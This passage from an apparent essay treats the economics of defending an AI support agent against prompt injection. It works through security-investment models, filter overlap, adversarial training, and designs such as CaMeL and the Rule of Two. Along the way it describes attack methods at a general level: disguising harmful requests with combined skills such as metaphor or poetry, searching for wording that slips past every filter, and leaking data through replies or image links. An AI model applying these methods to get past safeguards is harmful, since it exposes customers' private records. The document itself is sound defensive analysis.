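The return on further checking drops each time another target becomes as attractive to the attacker as those already guarded. Up to a coverage of 0.4, the database is the best target even when guarded, so all the checking goes there. At 0.4, an attack on the database is worth 6, the same as an attack on payments, so the firm has to guard both from then on. Lowering the attacker's gain by 1 now takes 1/10 of a unit of coverage at the database and 1/6 at payments, or 0.267 in total, which is a rate of 3.75 per unit. At a total coverage of 1.2, the source code becomes equally attractive, and lowering the gain by 1 takes 0.6 of a unit.

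Suppose one point of loss is worth $10,000, the firm faces one such attack a year, and a reviewer costs $30,000 a year (all illustrative). The firm should then hire 1.2 reviewers, because each extra reviewer saves at least $37,500 a year up to that point and only $16,700 beyond it. The answer is the same for any salary between those two figures. Deciding by average returns would lead the firm to hire too many reviewers. Two reviewers save $83,300 for $60,000, but the last 0.8 of a reviewer costs $24,000 and saves only $13,300.

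Against experts, whom the reviewer stops only half the time, returns eventually fall to zero. The first 0.8 of a unit lowers the loss by 5 per unit, and the next 0.53 lowers it by 1.9 per unit. By then the reviewer checks every action on the database and an expert still expects to gain 5 from attacking it, so hiring more reviewers of the same quality doesn't lower the loss any further.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

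Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect any set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, an attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v (the vulnerability) and costs the firm λ if it succeeds. The firm can spend z dollars on extra security, which lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). With L standing for t × λ, the firm's net benefit is

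(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

This is greatest where one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

The model assumes that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at v, and that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Enough spending can bring the chance of a breach as close to zero as the firm likes. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm cares only about average losses, that security has no fixed costs and that the loss is not catastrophic. They studied two families of breach function that fit:

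S = v / (αz + 1)ᵝ  and  S = vᵅᶻ⁺¹,

where α and β measure how productive the spending is.

For the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and a system that every attack breaches, the best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the expected loss to $200,000. For the second family, with the same α and L, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little loss to prevent, and above it each dollar reduces the vulnerability too little to be worth spending, so the most vulnerable system is not always the best one to protect.

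For both families of breach function, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, note that later work extended this result to every log-convex breach function, meaning one where each dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. If a share x of the original risk remains at the best level of spending, that spending is at most x × ln(1/x) times the loss expected without it, and x × ln(1/x) is never more than 1/e.

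### Where the 37% rule fails

The small firm expects to lose $357,000 a year without added defences, so the rule would limit its spending to about $131,000. But if the outbound controls cost $150,000 a year, the firm should still buy them, because they save $262,000. The rule fails here because the firm must buy all of the controls or none. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the limit, and most defences for an agent can't be bought in part.

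The rule can fail even when spending is perfectly divisible. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed breach functions that meet all the original assumptions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. With a slightly weaker smoothness condition, the figure can approach 100%. In the extreme case, returns barely fall as spending rises. If $90 of spending removes $100 of expected loss at a nearly constant rate, the firm should spend almost all of the $90. Willemson sees no reason to believe that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of breach functions describes a real system. A later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argues that the model also lacks a condition on how the remaining vulnerability depends on the original vulnerability.

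A more serious problem for an agent's defender is that the model fixes the threat in advance. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, where each attack raises the chance of another soon after. In one simulation, this raises the long-run attack rate to 2.5 times the base rate. They also let security lose value as it ages, and find that a firm does better by spending more just after an attack than by spending at a steady rate. But attackers in their model never respond to the defence.

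### Attackers who try harder when defences improve

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who sees the defence and chooses how many tries to pay for. If each try costs c, succeeds independently with probability s and wins a prize G, the attacker picks the number of tries y that maximises

G × [1 − (1 − s)ʸ] − c × y.

The table applies their solution to the illustrative prices used earlier, $10 a try and a $5,000 prize.

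| Chance of success per try | Attacker's best number of tries | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 96% |
| 1% | 161 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 183 | 60% |
| 0.3% | 135 | 33% |
| Below 0.2% | 0 | 0% |

Reducing the attacker's chance of success per try from 5% to 1% lowers their overall chance by only 16 percentage points, because they respond by trying more times. Another fivefold reduction, to 0.2%, removes the remaining 80 points, because attacking is no longer worthwhile. Since returns increase here, a firm that stopped after a disappointing first improvement could miss the more valuable second one.

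The best plan is therefore often to spend enough to deter the attacker completely or to spend nothing. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the prize and the defender's loss are both $100,000, and each try costs the attacker $10,000. If a try initially succeeds 75% of the time, deterrence costs about $72,000 by their formulas, while a defender who spends nothing would lose about $93,000. At an initial success rate of about 80%, deterrence becomes too expensive and the best plan is to spend nothing.

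Deterrence is a weaker argument when the agent reads email, because attempts can be very cheap. If automation cut the cost of an attempt to ten cents, the firm would have to reduce the success rate to below 0.002% to deter the same attacker.

### Defending against combinations of methods

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model an attacker who hides a harmful request with one or more "skills", such as metaphor, technical jargon or a poem. The defender has a limited budget, which stands for training costs, delay and lost usefulness as well as money. One unit of budget is enough to stop one harmful goal hidden by one combination of skills. The attacker looks for the least defended combination, so the defender's best plan is to spread the budget evenly over all combinations for the most common goal. The attacker's chance of success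 is then

1 − (budget ÷ number of combinations) × probability of the most common goal.

Suppose there are ten skills, the defender's budget is 10 and the most common goal accounts for half of all attacks. An attacker who uses one skill at a time has ten options and succeeds 50% of the time. Pairs of skills give 45 options and a success rate of 89%, and triples give 120 options and 96%. An extra unit of budget lowers the attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points against single skills, 1.1 against pairs and 0.4 against triples, in inverse proportion to the number of options.

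These numbers assume that defending against one combination never helps against another. If each unit spent on one pair gave even 5% as much protection against each of the other 44, the attacker's success rate with pairs would be 64%, not 89%. Wu and colleagues treat the no-transfer case as a conservative limit. Their more realistic version allows some transfer and has heavily disguised requests produce less useful answers. The attacker then does best with a moderate number of skills, and the defender gets diminishing returns from extra budget.

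Their own experiment suggests that the simple formula overestimates how much an attacker gains by combining skills. Against GPT-3.5 with a filter on requests and answers, the attacker got useful answers past the filter in 20% of attempts with two skills to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Using pairs of skills instead of single ones raised the rate only to 50%, whereas a version of the formula fitted to the 45% would have predicted 88%. Possible reasons include transfer between defences and heavier disguise making the answers less useful, but the experiment can't separate them.

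The researchers also propose misleading the attacker. The defender answers some malicious requests with harmless, uninformative text, so the attacker believes a well-defended combination is a weak point and concentrates on it. The defender then has to guard only one combination per goal. If the defender has a budget of 2 and three goals make up 50%, 30% and 20% of attacks, the attacker's success rate against pairs would fall from 98% to 20%.

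In tests on four models, this defence reduced successful attacks by 40% to 71%. But the researchers forced the attacker to use the best-defended combinations, so they measured how much the deception would help if it worked, not whether an attacker would fall for it. A customer-data thief would be hard to fool, because a thief who is also a customer can ask the agent for their own record and check whether it is real.

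### Does a defence carry over to new attacks?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and adds the successful attacks to its training data. Most of their models were classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email.

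Training against a strong attack that uses full access to the model also protected models of every size against a weaker attack. Training on random strings of text helped small models somewhat against the strong attack, but large ones less. After training on attacks at the end of a message, large models kept most of their resistance when the researchers moved the attack text slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. A defender can therefore expect some protection against similar attacks, but should test a defence against a new kind of attack before spending money on it for that purpose.

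The same experiments compare how much attackers and defenders gain from using more compute. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. After that, for a model of a given size, doubling the training compute increased the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate, but less than doubled it. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's (an illustrative rate), quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute needed for an attack.

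Training can still be worthwhile because a developer does it once, while in these tests the attacker had to repeat the work for each piece of text. Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues think the defender could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. Without safety training, however, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing an attacker needs to reach a given level of risk, also finds that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

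### Why a second filter adds less than the first

A small firm that rents its model can't retrain it, so it is more likely to buy filters. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack tree requires the same assumption.

Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each filter misses 2% of those, while 10% are skilful and each filter misses 82% of those (illustrative figures). Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two filters whose misses are independent within each group would both miss 6.8% of all attacks, almost seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. A third such filter lowers this only to 5.5%. An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by searching for wording that passes every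 filter.

If two filters each wrongly flag 1% of honest emails, and they flag different ones, together they wrongly flag 2%. The second filter then wastes as much attention as the first but prevents far less. To measure what the second filter adds, the firm should test it only on attacks that got past the first.

### Limits that hold against skilled attackers

Van hamme and colleagues compare prompt injection to code injection in ordinary software, because the attacker's instructions run with whatever powers the agent has. Skilful wording can get past a filter, but it can't give the agent tools or permissions the agent lacks.

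Suppose the firm's database let the agent look up only the record of the customer it is answering, which limited the loss from any leak to $10,000. With the outbound controls in place, the firm expects about 0.24 leaks a year, so its expected annual loss would fall from $95,000 to about $2,400 (illustrative, like the other figures). The firm would also have to limit the number of lookups and verify who sent each email. Otherwise a criminal group could pose as one customer after another and take their records one at a time.

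*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which applies the same idea to the agent's plan. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. Instructions hidden in the outside text can corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program.

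On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop would probably be larger for the support agent, because a request such as "Deal with this customer's email" doesn't contain enough information to write the program in advance. The right steps depend on what the customer wrote. The firm could write separate programs for refunds, address changes and other common requests, and pass the rest to an employee.

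Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a simpler guideline. In any one session, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The support agent has all three. It must read customer email, so the firm has to remove its access to records, remove its ability to send replies, or have a person supervise it.

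Supervising the agent by approving all 500 of its daily replies would take more than eight hours a day at one minute each, and cost about $122,000 a year at $40 an hour. That is more than the $95,000 the firm still expects to lose with outbound controls, so it would not pay for itself even if it stopped every leak. Approving only the 5% of replies that contain customer data would cost about $6,000 a year, and would pay for itself if it prevented 7% of the remaining loss. The rule is also only a rough guide to safety. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files complies with it if the files are neither private nor sensitive, but could still do damage.

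Work from 2026 supports these designs, with some reservations. Van hamme and colleagues recommend separate models for planning and execution, but only as one layer among several. Narisetty and colleagues' warning about fixed benchmarks also applies here, so a firm should attack its own version of the design before relying on the limit.

### When to stop

For each defence it could add, the firm should estimate the loss it would prevent, given the defences already in place and after attackers have adapted. It should then subtract the full cost, including losses from false alarms, delays and work the agent can no longer do. The firm should buy the option with the largest net saving, recalculate the others, and repeat until no remaining option has a positive net saving.

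The order matters because defences overlap. The next table shows how much the firm's illustrative filter saves per year by itself and after the firm adds the outbound controls.

| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | $64,000 | $65,000 | $11,000 | $139,000 |
| Filter added to outbound controls | $4,000 | $11,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

(The entries are rounded separately.) The filter's value falls by 86%, although it works no worse. If the firm also limited the agent to one customer's record, the filter could save at most $2,400.

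Without that record limit, the decision depends on the cost of false alarms. Suppose the filter costs $4,000 a year. At the earlier false alarm rate of 1%, reviewing its alarms costs about $3,900 a year at $40 an hour. The filter also delays 1,825 honest emails, which adds about $9,100 if each delay costs the firm an average of $5 in goodwill and repeat messages. The total is $17,000, so the filter is just worth buying. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the total would be $30,000 and the filter would not be worth buying. It breaks even at a rate of about 1.2%.

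The cost of a defence also includes the legitimate work it blocks. If the outbound controls stop the agent from handling ten legitimate requests a day, and an employee spends five minutes on each, the controls cost about $12,000 more a year. They save $262,000, so they would still be worth buying at most plausible prices.

The firm should also consider defences in groups, because judging them one at a time can lead it to stop spending too early. Restricting only the agent's mail saves $119,000 a year, and cleaning only the image links saves $38,000, since attackers use whichever exit is still open. Doing both saves $262,000. If each defence cost $125,000 a year, neither would be worth buying alone, but the two together would be.

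The filter's $3,000 net saving is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. More than half of the filter's benefit comes from stopping medium attackers, and the firm estimates that they run between 0.5 and 8 campaigns a year. Over that range, the filter saves between $12,000 and $53,000 a year before its own cost, and it pays for itself only if there are more than about one and a half medium campaigns a year. Before signing a long contract, the firm could run the filter for a month without blocking anything. It would learn the false alarm rate on its own mail, and the attacks the filter flagged would improve its estimate of how often attackers come.
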